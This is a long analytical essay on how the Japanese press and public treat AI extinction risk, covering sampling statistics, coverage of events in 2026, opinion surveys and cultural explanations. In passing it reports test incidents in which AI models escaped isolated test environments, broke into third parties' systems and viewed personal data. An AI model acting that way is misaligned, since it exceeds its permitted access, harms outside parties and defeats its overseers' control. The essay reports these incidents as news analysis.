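The Yomiuri–NTT proposal describes a large-scale catastrophe short of extinction. In its scenario, people can no longer trust what they read, their institutions fail, and they fight each other. No AI system has to escape human control, and the survivors could in principle rebuild a democracy. It would become an extinction scenario if one added a nuclear war that nobody survives, but the reported text doesn't include one. A coder might still classify the proposal as existential risk because it contains the words "humanity", "collapse" and "war".

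Both companies had something to gain from the remedies. A newspaper benefits if the law protects its articles and if frightened readers come to value checked information. NTT had started selling its own language model, tsuzumi, in March 2024, and rules that favour accuracy over attention might suit a domestic supplier with corporate customers. The companies could still be right. Their proposal also counts against the view that the Japanese press only supports AI, because the country's largest daily publicly asked for restrictions more than a year before Parliament passed a law designed largely to promote the technology.

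The company's proposal shows what the Yomiuri's management was prepared to sign, but not how many articles the paper's reporters wrote making similar points.

### Break-ins, jobs and other familiar worries

News stories often report cyberattack and privacy dangers together. TBS's *「AI開発競争で人類滅亡も」米アンソロピックの研究者が退職* (2026), published on 10 September, reported that one of Anthropic's models had broken into a third party's system during a test in January and had been able to view personal information. It was the fourth such case Anthropic had disclosed. TBS put this at the end of a story with a headline about human extinction, so a researcher who recorded only one danger per article would miss the break-in.

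Japanese news also covers job loss, although the government prefers to talk about labour shortages. TV Asahi's *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026) analyses why AI developers had started to talk about slowing down. Below it, the network's website linked to another story, in which Bill Gates named the jobs that AI would eliminate, with a headline about a coming scramble for "human jobs". The same worry came up during Tanioka's visits to high schools in Tokushima, but the authority cited here is Gates, an American.

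Both the Yomiuri–NTT proposal and the complaint about false summaries raise concerns about disinformation. Japanese parents and teachers presumably worry about AI-written homework as much as those elsewhere, but none of the four studies counted articles on education, disinformation or privacy, so the share of coverage each receives is unknown. Copyright is the best-documented harm partly because lawsuits produce records in English.

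### What the claim of scarcity rests on

The four studies support the claim only indirectly, because none was designed to find stories about extinction. Their findings are consistent with such stories being rare, but each study would also have missed a fair number of them if there had been any.

The rest of the evidence is impressions. People who follow the Japanese press say they seldom see talk of extinction, and AI risk advocates who work in Japan say much the same. These impressions deserve some weight, because someone who has read the Asahi daily for years would probably notice if it covered human extinction every week. But a regular reader of one newspaper doesn't see the other four, a foreign observer may see only the English editions, and an advocate may be judging by how often reporters call. Any impression formed before September 2026 may also be out of date.

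"Scarce" could mean that stories about extinction are few in number, that they make up a small share of all AI stories, or that their share is smaller than in the British or American press. One of these can be true without the others. If the British share were just as small as the Japanese one, for example, the small share would not need an explanation specific to Japan.

### How much an empty sample proves

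If someone reads a random sample of Japanese AI stories and finds no existential-risk framing, how strongly this suggests that such framing is almost absent from the coverage as a whole depends on the size of the sample.

Let *p* be the true share of AI stories that use the frame. The chance that one randomly chosen story doesn't use it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such stories all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest share that remains reasonably compatible with an empty sample is the one for which this chance is 5%:

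(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. For illustration, the last column below assumes the five dailies together publish 10,000 AI stories a year.

| Stories read, none with the frame | Largest compatible share | Stories a year, out of 10,000 |
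|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

A sample of 30 stories is nearly useless for measuring how rare talk of extinction is. If none of the 30 mentions it, newspapers might never mention it, or they might run nearly three stories about it every day. De Boer and colleagues drew about 30 articles from The Japan Times, so even if they had coded for catastrophe and found none, the true share could have been as high as 10%. If ten editorials didn't mention extinction, the true share could be as high as 26% (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/*n* for so small a sample).

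A thousand stories would answer much of the question, but only if the sample were random and the coders made no mistakes. If the coders recognised four out of five extinction stories, the limit would rise from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%. Finding one real example in the thousand would raise it to about 0.5%. Many regional papers also print the same Kyodo copy, and a thousand clippings that contain 200 distinct stories provide about as much information as 200 clippings.

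The dates of collection matter even more. Suppose 100 of the year's 10,000 AI stories use the frame, and 80 of those appear in September and October, when 2,000 AI stories are published. The share is 4% in those two months, 0.25% in the rest of the year, and 1% overall. A researcher who stopped collecting in August would report a figure four times too low, and one who started in September would report a figure four times too high. Something like this may have happened in 2026.

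### From a test escape to a warning of extinction

The events of 2026 were a good test of the Japanese press because the alarming claims came from people business reporters already followed. An editor who thought extinction was too speculative for a news page could still report that the head of a famous company had raised it.

It is not known how the five national dailies and NHK responded. The dailies keep much of their output behind paywalls, so they may have printed articles even though a web search found none. The Japanese-language coverage discussed here comes from commercial television, a business website, a party newspaper, a foreign agency's Japanese service and the Japanese edition of an American magazine.

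The first event took place in July, when a model that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack abilities in an isolated environment found a weakness in that environment, got out and attacked another company's systems. The TBS and TV Asahi stories that describe the incident are from September, when it had become background to a larger story, so they don't show how prominent it was in July.

They do show how Japanese journalists had come to interpret the incident. TBS introduced it as a case of AI 暴走 (*bōsō*, "running out of control"), and TV Asahi wrote that such 暴走 was already a reality. Both used the word in its most serious sense, so excluding it from a search as too noisy would have made the stories harder to find.

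A Japanese reader could also find a less frightening interpretation. MIT Technology Review Japan's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), apparently a translation from the American edition, argued that the hacking incident pointed to a model that training had left defective, not to one that was too clever. It asked whether the companies calling for a slowdown wanted to reduce risk or to contain a crisis of their own. Better engineering might be enough to fix a defective model. That is only partly reassuring, because people who fear losing control of AI worry, among other things, that training will spoil a system without its developers noticing.

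The warnings of extinction began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years doing AI research there and at OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a second warning, from a colleague of Coxon's still at Anthropic.

TBS covered Coxon's story within two days. Its headline used 人類滅亡 ("downfall of humankind") without qualification, and the first sentence repeated the idea. The story relayed Coxon's accusation that both companies were rushing towards superintelligence and putting everyone's lives at risk, and the claim that AI developers sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. It also reported Coxon's proposed remedy, which included a temporary ban on improving the performance of AI models, and a reply from the OpenAI co-founder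 John Schulman, who wanted the two companies to stop feuding and coordinate their pace. Only the last three of its eight paragraphs dealt with hacking incidents. The story clearly frames AI as an existential risk, but it summarises social media posts and company disclosures and shows no sign that TBS interviewed anyone.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AFPBB News published Agence France-Presse's report in Japanese the next morning, Japanese time, as *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026). The report placed the appeal in the context of growing concern about superintelligence, and its headline added that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper, covered the story on 15 September in *ＡＩ開発 減速呼び掛け* (2026), which quoted Amodei's blog on the seriousness of the risks under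 a subheading about AI surpassing human control.

### A Japanese correspondent argues for the brakes

TV Asahi's analysis, published the same day, is the most interesting of the Japanese pieces because its author, the network's New York bureau chief, took a position. The first subheading was a quotation, "AI may drive humanity to extinction". Under it, the bureau chief argued that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, so progress no longer follows the pace people had planned for, and that models have already left their test environments and entered real systems. An engineer who built such models has resigned because he couldn't take responsibility for them, which the bureau chief called a weighty fact.

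The second half is about whether anyone can slow down. OpenAI had delayed its next-generation model in August because of cybersecurity concerns, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Countries face the same problem. If the United States slowed down, China might take the lead in a technology with military uses, and Donald Trump had said that losing the race worried him more. The bureau chief accepted that the dilemma was real but still concluded that AI development should slow down to buy time, because winning the race would be pointless if humans lost control of AI along the way.

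In that signed piece, a senior journalist at a national network argued for slowing AI down, writing in Japanese for a general audience. The journalist did not dismiss the extinction claim as an American eccentricity. The piece is a counterexample to the idea that the Japanese press sees AI only as a growth industry.

The business press also covered the subject. On 6 October, Toyo Keizai Online, the website of a long-established business publisher, ran *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* by a Japanese guest writer, Munenori Taniguchi (2026). The headline begins with the words "AI will destroy us", and the article traced how Coxon's warning had grown into an international debate about slowing development. Taniguchi asked how to balance safety against competition among the United States, China and Europe. The site filed the article under business, in a series on cybersecurity, and tagged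 it with Microsoft and Nvidia. Toyo Keizai covered extinction once the idea began to affect what large companies might do, which qualifies the guess, based on Kawashima's cyborg counts, that business publications would have little use for it.

MIT Technology Review Japan also put the question bluntly in *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026) ("Will AI destroy humanity?"). The article consists entirely of translated answers from the American edition's staff to questions left over from an online event for subscribers.

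These headlines illustrate the keyword problem on a small scale. TBS used the noun 滅亡, TV Asahi's subheading used 絶滅, and Toyo Keizai and MIT Technology Review Japan both used the verb 滅ぼす. A search of the headlines for 人類滅亡 would have found one of the four stories.

### The Security Council and the delayed model

On 23 September Amodei and Altman appeared before the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Amodei's belief that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" and Altman's remark that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei wanted common standards for testing, a way to verify what models can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, backed global standards, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios,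 opposed any new global governance structure.

Akahata's *ＡＩ企業代表「国際基準作りを」* (2026) reported the meeting two days later. The Associated Press had led with the risk to all humanity, while Akahata's headline was about the companies' call for international standards to deal with it. Both headlines were accurate accounts of the same speeches. Two headlines aren't enough to show a national pattern, but a proper comparison of the coverage would look for this kind of difference.

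Akahata returned to the subject in an editorial on 1 October, *ＡＩと人類の未来* (2026) ("AI and the future of humanity"). It called for regulation of AI development and an urgent international agreement to stop the risks, which it said could not be left unattended for a moment. The editorial opposed Washington's position, as the Communist Party newspaper usually does, and its demand for controls on large American companies fit the paper's existing philosophy, so it is poor evidence of what the Yomiuri or the Nikkei would say. Editorials from the five dailies on the same meeting would be much better evidence, because they would show whether newspapers that had argued over regulation in response to the government's plan now thought the danger extended to human survival.

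The last, quieter event came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The proposals in the accompanying essay included mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and a block on training or releasing models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

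A web search in Japanese finds no story on the delay, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because some coverage is behind paywalls and the announcement is only days old. It would be surprising if Nikkei had ignored it, because Anthropic had just completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion, and a postponed product at a newly listed company is ordinary business news. For the same reason, a Nikkei story on the delay wouldn't necessarily be an example of existential-risk framing. It might explain why Amodei thinks the next few years are dangerous, or how a six-week delay will affect the share price.

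### Scarce, or mostly imported?

The table lists the Japanese-language pieces on the September warnings and the Security Council meeting, roughly by date, with the origin of each.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Who wrote it | What it mainly presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBS | 10 September | TBS, from foreign posts and disclosures | Extinction |
| AFPBB News | 13 September | Foreign agency | A call to slow down |
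| Akahata | 15 September | Unclear, possibly agency copy | A call to slow down |
| TV Asahi | 15 September | Its New York bureau chief | Loss of control, extinction |
| MIT Technology Review Japan | September | Apparently the American edition | Doubts about the companies' motives |
| MIT Technology Review Japan | September | The American edition's staff | Whether AI could cause extinction |
| Akahata | 25 September | Unclear, possibly agency copy | International standards |
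| Akahata | 1 October | Editorial writers | Need for an international agreement |
| Toyo Keizai Online | 6 October | Japanese guest writer | The debate over slowing down |

Nine pieces from six outlets in about four weeks are enough to disprove the claim that Japanese media ignore existential risk entirely, but not to show whether coverage of it is rare. All nine turned up because they concern these events, so they are not a representative sample, and the total number of AI stories is unknown. If the same outlets published 2,000 AI stories in that time, nine would be less than half a percent. There were certainly more than nine relevant stories, but nobody knows how many more.

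"Mostly imported" is a better description of the autumn's coverage, though it fits the events reported more than the articles themselves. Only three of the nine pieces clearly came from foreign newsrooms. At least four were written in Japanese for Japanese readers, and two of those, the TV Asahi analysis and the Akahata editorial, made their own arguments for restraint. The resignation, the blog post and the speeches behind the coverage came from abroad, but that is partly because the sample was built around four events in America. A fairer test would be to search for Japanese stories on extinction that were not prompted by a foreign event, such as an interview with a worried researcher in Kyoto or a series that a newspaper commissioned in a quiet month. If those are rare even in a large sample, the warnings really are imported.

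The two television stories suggest that they may be. Everyone TBS and TV Asahi named was an executive, researcher or politician in the United States, and neither story quoted a Japanese scientist, company or minister. TV Asahi's bureau chief wanted humanity to slow down but didn't mention anything Japan could do. The stories framed the problem as human survival, held a few American companies responsible, and left the remedy to those companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing.

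## Is the Japanese public as relaxed about AI as the coverage suggests?

Surveys don't place Japan among AI's keenest supporters, which suggests that newspapers presenting AI as a cure for economic decline haven't won their readers over. But the surveys don't show an alarmed public either. The answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question, and very few pollsters have asked Japanese people about extinction.

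### More than half choose the middle answer

The best recent international comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In early 2025, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample in Japan and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel".

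| | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% | 55% |

Japan ranked 20th for concern, below every Western country in the survey (though only a point below Germany), and its excitement matched the median. Its most notable result was the 55% who said they were equally concerned and excited, a share that only South Korea exceeded. That answer can't be read as calm, because it would suit both a programmer who loves AI and worries about it a great deal and a pensioner who has never given it much thought.

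Lack of exposure doesn't explain the middle answers. In Japan 53% told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, the highest share in any country surveyed, against 47% in the United States and 41% in Britain. The figure was 77% among Japanese adults under 35 and 39% among those aged 50 and over. Pew didn't ask what they had heard or read.

Japanese respondents seem pessimistic about AI regulation. Only 41% had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", which put Japan 21st, and another 21% weren't sure. They trusted the United States as much as their own country, and were more likely than people in any other country to answer "not sure" about the United States and the European Union.

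### The "AI pessimism" argument

*AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article the Tokyo-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation published in March 2026, calls Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic". Its main evidence is a 2024 Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. The Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society over the next three to five years. Their answers differed most from those in other Asian countries and were much like those in several Western ones.

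The foundation offers three possible causes. People who expect the economy to do badly may see automation as a threat to their jobs. People who distrust government and business may extend that distrust to a technology that both promote, as some did with the national identity card, My Number. And people who seldom use AI have little experience of its benefits, although the foundation grants that pessimism could also be why they don't use it.

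Some of the supporting figures are weaker than they look. The claim that around 70% of the population favours stricter regulation of AI development rests on a Kyodo poll from April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The finding that only 36% of 18-year-olds had used generative AI is from September 2023, and one of the studies on fear of job loss is from 2017. The article also says that "most" Japanese people give two reasons for not using AI, that they don't need it and that they don't know how to use it, but its figures are 40% and "over 40%".

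The claim of low use is better supported. The communications ministry found that 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024. The foundation cites an OECD figure that about 19% of employees in Japan use AI at work, compared with 30–55% in comparable countries. Both figures are old for such a fast-changing technology.

Low trust is a plausible cause but doesn't fit all of the Pew results. Germans and Japanese gave almost identical answers about excitement and concern, yet 70% of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI. If distrust simply made people more worried, the Japanese should have been much more worried than the Germans. Poushter and colleagues did find that people who were enthusiastic about AI generally had more trust in their own country to regulate it, but the trust could be a result of the enthusiasm rather than its cause, since someone who likes AI has less reason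 to demand a strict regulator.

The evidence for the economic explanation is close to circular. The foundation cites research in which people who feared that AI would take their jobs had more negative views of AI, but that fear is itself a negative view of AI. A better test would be whether people who are pessimistic about wages and pensions in general also expect less from AI, after controlling for how they think it will affect their own work. It would also help to know whether people who fear being replaced have heard the government's favourite argument, that AI will fill vacancies nobody wants.

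The article lists worries about privacy, unreliable answers, copyright, jobs and the effect on students' thinking, which are much the same present harms that Japanese newspapers report. Nothing in it concerns extinction. "Pessimism" here mostly means that people don't expect much good from AI. Someone can hold that view because they think AI is overrated, which is nearly the opposite of thinking that it could take over the world.

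### People who seldom tick "agree"

Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and the same sentence ending in "excited". *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the 2025 answers to eight of these statements by country. Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement across them. Worldwide, 52% of respondents said AI products make them nervous and 59% said the benefits of these products outweigh the drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

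Low agreement with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI looks more like a habit of not agreeing than like pessimism. Suppose nervousness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each of two countries. People in the first country tick "agree" if their nervousness is above 40, and people in the second only if it is above 70. The pollster will report that 60% of the first country is nervous and 30% of the second. If people treat the question about excitement in the same way, the second country will appear both less nervous and less excited, although the two populations feel the same.

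The question format can change how countries rank. Ipsos (2026) reports that 79% of Indians and 76% of Indonesians are excited about AI, and it places Japan apart from both the enthusiastic Asian countries and the more nervous Australia and New Zealand. But when Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, only 16% of Indians and 14% of Indonesians said they were more excited than concerned, no more than in Japan. A quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer. Much of the gap between Japan and the rest of Asia may come from how readily people agree that they are excited, since 63% of Indians also told Ipsos they were nervous.

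The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, conducted for the British government in 2023, gives a clearer sign of the habit. It covered nine countries, with 1,137 adults in Japan. More Japanese respondents thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits than thought the reverse. Yet Japan also had the lowest support of the nine countries for having independent experts test powerful AI (59%) and for having a government-backed institute evaluate it (51%). Such low support for safety tests is odd among people who see more risk than benefit, but less odd if they are unusually slow to agree with anything.

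Researchers can partly correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional person ("Keiko uses AI at work but worries about it every week. How nervous is she?") and using the answers to calibrate each country's scale. None of these surveys seems to have done so. Comparing answers within Japan is a safer use of the existing data, because the habit affects everyone there more or less alike.

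### Worry about something nobody has thought of

The most detailed Japanese-language survey of this kind is *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a Waseda University study of how the public perceives the risks of AI. In December 2024, 1,000 people aged 20 to 69 answered online. When asked whether the development of AI had more pluses or more minuses, 46.0% chose pluses, 16.2% chose minuses and 37.8% were in the middle. AI scored below space exploration but above nuclear power, genetically modified crops and cultured meat. These answers point the opposite way from the British survey's finding a year earlier, though the wording and sample were different. Tanibe warns that volunteers on a web panel probably lean towards technology, and 35.4% of the respondents had used generative AI, well above the ministry's figure of 26.7%.

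The same people also saw many risks in AI. Tanibe asked about six risks of AI becoming widespread, including unemployment, too much trust in AI, weaker mental abilities and damage to human dignity. The one they endorsed most strongly was the vaguest, that AI would bring risks nobody had ever imagined, which 65.8% expected. This answer shouldn't be read as a sense of existential danger that people lack the words for. Anyone who remembers what social media did to teenagers could agree that a new technology will bring surprises, and human extinction is a risk people have already imagined in many films.

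None of the six risks was extinction or loss of control. Tanibe came closest by asking whether developers should continue developing AI that does many kinds of intellectual work in one system, a description meant to stand for artificial general intelligence. The average answer was 3.58 on a scale from 1 (they should not) to 5 (they should). People who thought such a system might kill everyone would presumably have chosen a lower number, but the description emphasised versatility rather than power, so respondents could easily have pictured a better chatbot.

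### Extinction, asked once and indirectly

The British survey did ask Japanese respondents about extinction risk from AI. In October 2023 the polling company Deltapoll asked people in all nine countries whether "the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, wording taken from the statement that Amodei and Legg had signed that year. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and disagreement was no higher than 13% in any country. The published summary gives no separate figure for Japan, but these ranges mean that between 40% and 56% of Japanese respondents agreed, at least as many as in Germany, and that at least 31% neither agreed nor disagreed or had no view.

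Deltapoll also asked about humans losing control of AI. More than half of respondents were worried about it in "nearly all" of the countries, so Japan could be an exception.

People can agree that a risk deserves priority without believing it is likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sensibly agree with the statement, which already assumes there is a risk to mitigate. Tanibe's study shows how much judgements of likelihood and badness can differ. Respondents rated separately how likely various uses and leaks of personal data were and how bad they would be for society. They rated companies training AI on what users type into chatbots as both the most likely and the least bad. Few would dispute that extinction would be bad, so the useful question is how likely people think it is, and no published poll of a Japanese sample appears to have included that question.

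Polls elsewhere suggest that the result of a Japanese poll would depend a good deal on its wording. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses an American poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction was more concerned about something else. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, people chose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country included AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. Japan was not in that poll, but it was one of 15 countries in a larger one that Zhang and Johnson describe in *AI becomes a top global concern*. Slightly more than one in three people in the larger poll counted AI development among the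 biggest worries of the next five years, but that figure combines all 15 countries, and "AI development" could cover many different worries.

### What opinion can reveal about the news

If the Japanese public were more pessimistic about AI than its newspapers, that would count against the idea that people simply take their opinions from the press. There is some evidence of such a gap, mainly the low expectations in the Ipsos survey and the low trust in Pew's. But the gap is smaller than the phrase "AI pessimism" implies. The pessimism is mild in Pew's figures and absent from Tanibe's overall ratings, and newspapers that sue AI companies and write editorials about regulation were never uniformly positive.

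News can also influence which dangers people think about without changing how hopeful they are overall. If Japanese coverage does this, the public would worry about leaks and jobs but seldom think of extinction unprompted. Deltapoll's question can't detect this because it mentioned extinction. An open question ("What, if anything, worries you about AI?") would work better, especially if somebody had asked it both before and after September 2026. Tanibe, Pew and Deltapoll all finished their interviews well before those warnings.

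The closest thing to a direct test is a small result in Tanibe's data. People more interested in science and technology news were slightly more likely to expect unimagined risks from AI, even after Tanibe controlled for age, sex, scientific knowledge and several other factors. A one standard deviation rise in interest went with a 0.083 standard deviation rise in that worry, and interest had no clear connection with any of the other five risks. Tanibe suggests that these people see constant reports of rapid progress and conclude that nobody can predict where AI is going. If so, upbeat stories about new products might be making their most attentive readers a little more uneasy. But Tanibe measured interest, not what people had read or watched, and people who already find technology unsettling may follow news about it for that reason.

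## Do friendly robots and religious tradition explain it?

Culture is the most familiar explanation for the way Japan covers AI, but it explains a small part of it at best. According to this argument, Japanese readers and editors don't take the idea of machines turning on humanity very seriously because they grew up with stories about robots that help people, and because Shinto and Buddhist tradition allows that an object may have a spirit. But most surveys find the Japanese no warmer towards robots than other people, and nobody has shown that the stories influence news coverage.

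### Helpful robots and the spirits in things

Much of the argument relies on two characters. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy (鉄腕アトム), a boy robot who keeps the peace among humans, first appeared in a manga in 1951. Doraemon, a robot cat from the 22nd century who looks after a feeble schoolboy, followed around 1970. In *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会*, a paper submitted in November 2016, Ueda and Kimura of Edogawa University credit such characters with giving the Japanese a "friend feeling" (友達感) towards AI. They contrast this with American comics, where the heroes are humans with special powers and the robots are sidekicks or villains. They add that Western engineers want to build servants rather than friends.

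Taro Aso, then the finance minister, made the same case at the Asian Development Bank's annual meeting in May 2016, when somebody asked whether investing in robots would put people out of work. In the reply Ueda and Kimura quote, Aso said the Japanese don't fear that robots will use humans, and he credited manga for this. Astro Boy and Doraemon appear when people are in trouble, he said, so few Japanese worry that robots will take their jobs.

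Tezuka made the religious half of the argument when explaining why Japan's robot industry did so well. Sun (2021) quotes him in *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究*, a doctoral thesis on robots in Japanese popular culture. According to Tezuka, the Japanese have since ancient times seen a personality in mountains, rivers, grass and trees, and loved them as equals. He says they know a robot is a lifeless mechanical doll but still grant it a spirit.

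*ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* (Odori 2022), by a historian of Protestantism, gives examples of such ideas being applied to machines. Buddhist priests have held funerals for Sony's AIBO robot dogs since 2015, with working AIBOs taking part. At Kanda Myojin, a Tokyo shrine, Shinto priests bless old computers before their owners throw them away. A Zen master reportedly said that robots are already enlightened. The scholar Takuji Okuno calls this outlook "techno-animism" (animism is the belief that natural things and objects have souls) and contrasts it with Christianity, which separates God, humans and everything else fairly clearly.

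The technologist Joi Ito added a historical reason in his 2018 essay *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. The blog post *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022) quotes it at length. Ito suspects that slave-owning societies feared uprisings and that Westerners have transferred this fear to robots. Japan had a form of slavery, but never on an industrial scale.

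The religious contrast between Japan and the West is less sharp than it first appears. Odori describes a robot priest that chants sutras for 50,000 yen, when a human priest might charge 200,000. By 2019 it was known to have performed one funeral, and critics said that empty chanting by a mindless machine insulted the dead. A robot pastor blessed visitors in Wittenberg, Luther's town, in 2017 for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation. A few disapproved, but most queued happily. A Presbyterian minister in Florida has raised the possibility of baptising intelligent machines.

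Ito's theory does not easily explain the first robots. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. The word comes from an old term for forced labour, which fits Ito's argument, but Čapek's compatriots had a history of serfdom rather than an industrial slave trade.

### From a comic to a news page

Religious tradition and stories about friendly robots can explain the coverage only if they make people comfortable with robots. That comfort must then extend to AI, and newspaper editors and readers must share it. Finally, it must lead editors to reject articles about AI as a danger to humanity, or never to think of commissioning them.

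De Boer and colleagues found that English-language newspapers in Asia were warmer about companion robots than Western ones. They had expected this because of Confucian and animist tradition. But they also expected Eastern newspapers to be upbeat about the economy, because they thought Confucian societies go along with government policy. So even if their finding is right, we can't tell from it whether the warmth reflects a love of robots or a habit of following the official line.

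An effect that has to pass through several links also weakens quickly. Suppose that each of three links has a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for survey research, and that nothing else connects the two ends. In a simple linear model, the correlation between the ends is the product of the three:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

A newspaper study would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Links between countries could be stronger than links between individuals, but each would still need evidence, and researchers have mostly studied the first.

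Culture also can't explain the timing of the coverage. Religious tradition changes over centuries, but Japanese television went from the usual AI stories to headlines about human extinction within days in September 2026. Culture might still explain why such stories were rare before then.

*Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* does extend the robot argument to AI that threatens humanity, based on anecdotes. One came from a commenter, Erusian, who had met engineers in many countries and found almost no fear of AI catastrophe outside the United States. Erusian, who admitted to speculating, suggested that Westerners imagined robots before they had any, and so imagined them as rivals. East Asians, in this account, first met modern machines in the hands of better-armed Europeans, so they learned to fear the Europeans and told stories about capturing the enemy's technology.

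This explanation fits the Japanese government's talk of a "counter-offensive" in AI better than Shinto does, because it predicts a fear of having too little technology. But the history behind it is shaky, since audiences in Tokyo had seen a robot uprising on stage in *R.U.R.* in 1924, half a century before industrial robots spread through Japanese factories.

### Are the Japanese fonder of robots?

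In *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022) review international comparisons and conclude that the evidence doesn't show the Japanese to be generally more positive about robots than other people. Studies in this area often use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, in which people rate 14 statements from 1 to 5. Six of the statements are about dealing with robots, five are about robots' effect on society and three are about emotional contact with them.

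In a 2005 survey of 96 people, Bartneck and colleagues found the Japanese more concerned about robots' effect on society than the Dutch or the Chinese, according to De Boer and colleagues. The survey measured this concern with five statements. One is that robots will come to rule society, which is closer to existential risk than most research on robots. The others are about robots having emotions, robots becoming like living creatures, people relying on robots too much, and harm to children's minds. The following year, Bartneck's group surveyed 467 people from seven cultural backgrounds and again did not find the Japanese especially warm towards robots.

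Besides asking for opinions, MacDorman and colleagues (2009) gave 731 people at universities in Japan and the United States an implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Most people sort faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. Both nationalities associated robots with danger and humans with pleasantness, and they did so to a similar degree.

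Haring and colleagues (2014) found that the Japanese were no more positive about robots than Europeans were, although the Japanese saw more robots in the media. In a second study, Australians rated a lifelike android more favourably than the Japanese did. Kamide and colleagues (2017) found that Americans were more welcoming to social robots than the Japanese were, even when the researchers described machines with more bad features than good ones.

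The main contrary results come from Nomura, who had also worked with Bartneck. In an online survey, Nomura and colleagues (2015) found that British people were more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people were, and Nomura reported a similar contrast in 2017 from a sample of 200. According to De Boer and colleagues, the 2015 difference held regardless of religion, which makes it harder to attribute to Shinto.

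These studies are small. Koga and colleagues looked at five of them and found that the number of people standing in for a whole culture ranged from 20 to 400, with a median of 68. For two groups of 68, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

1.96 × √(1/68 + 1/68) ≈ 0.34

The Japanese could therefore be a little fonder of robots than other people without a typical study detecting it. Few of the researchers used proper random samples, either. Still, several found the Japanese *less* positive about robots, and a modest fondness hidden by small samples would hardly explain a national press that ignored existential risk.

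The Japanese reluctance to tick "agree" complicates the results. Eleven of the 14 statements are hostile to robots, so someone who rarely agrees with anything will seem relaxed about robots. If Bartneck's Japanese respondents had this habit, they may have been even more worried about robots' effect on society than their scores showed. The three statements about emotion are friendly (one is that talking to a robot would be relaxing), and researchers reverse their scores, so the same reluctance would make respondents seem cold toward robots.

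Treating "the East" as one culture is also risky. De Boer and colleagues cite a 2018 index in which 65% of Chinese respondents thought AI and robotics would create jobs, compared with 22% of Japanese and 23% of Americans. Aso may have been right that Astro Boy is a comfort, but the Japanese respondents were no more hopeful than the Americans that AI and robotics would create jobs.

### Do believers in spirits like AI more?

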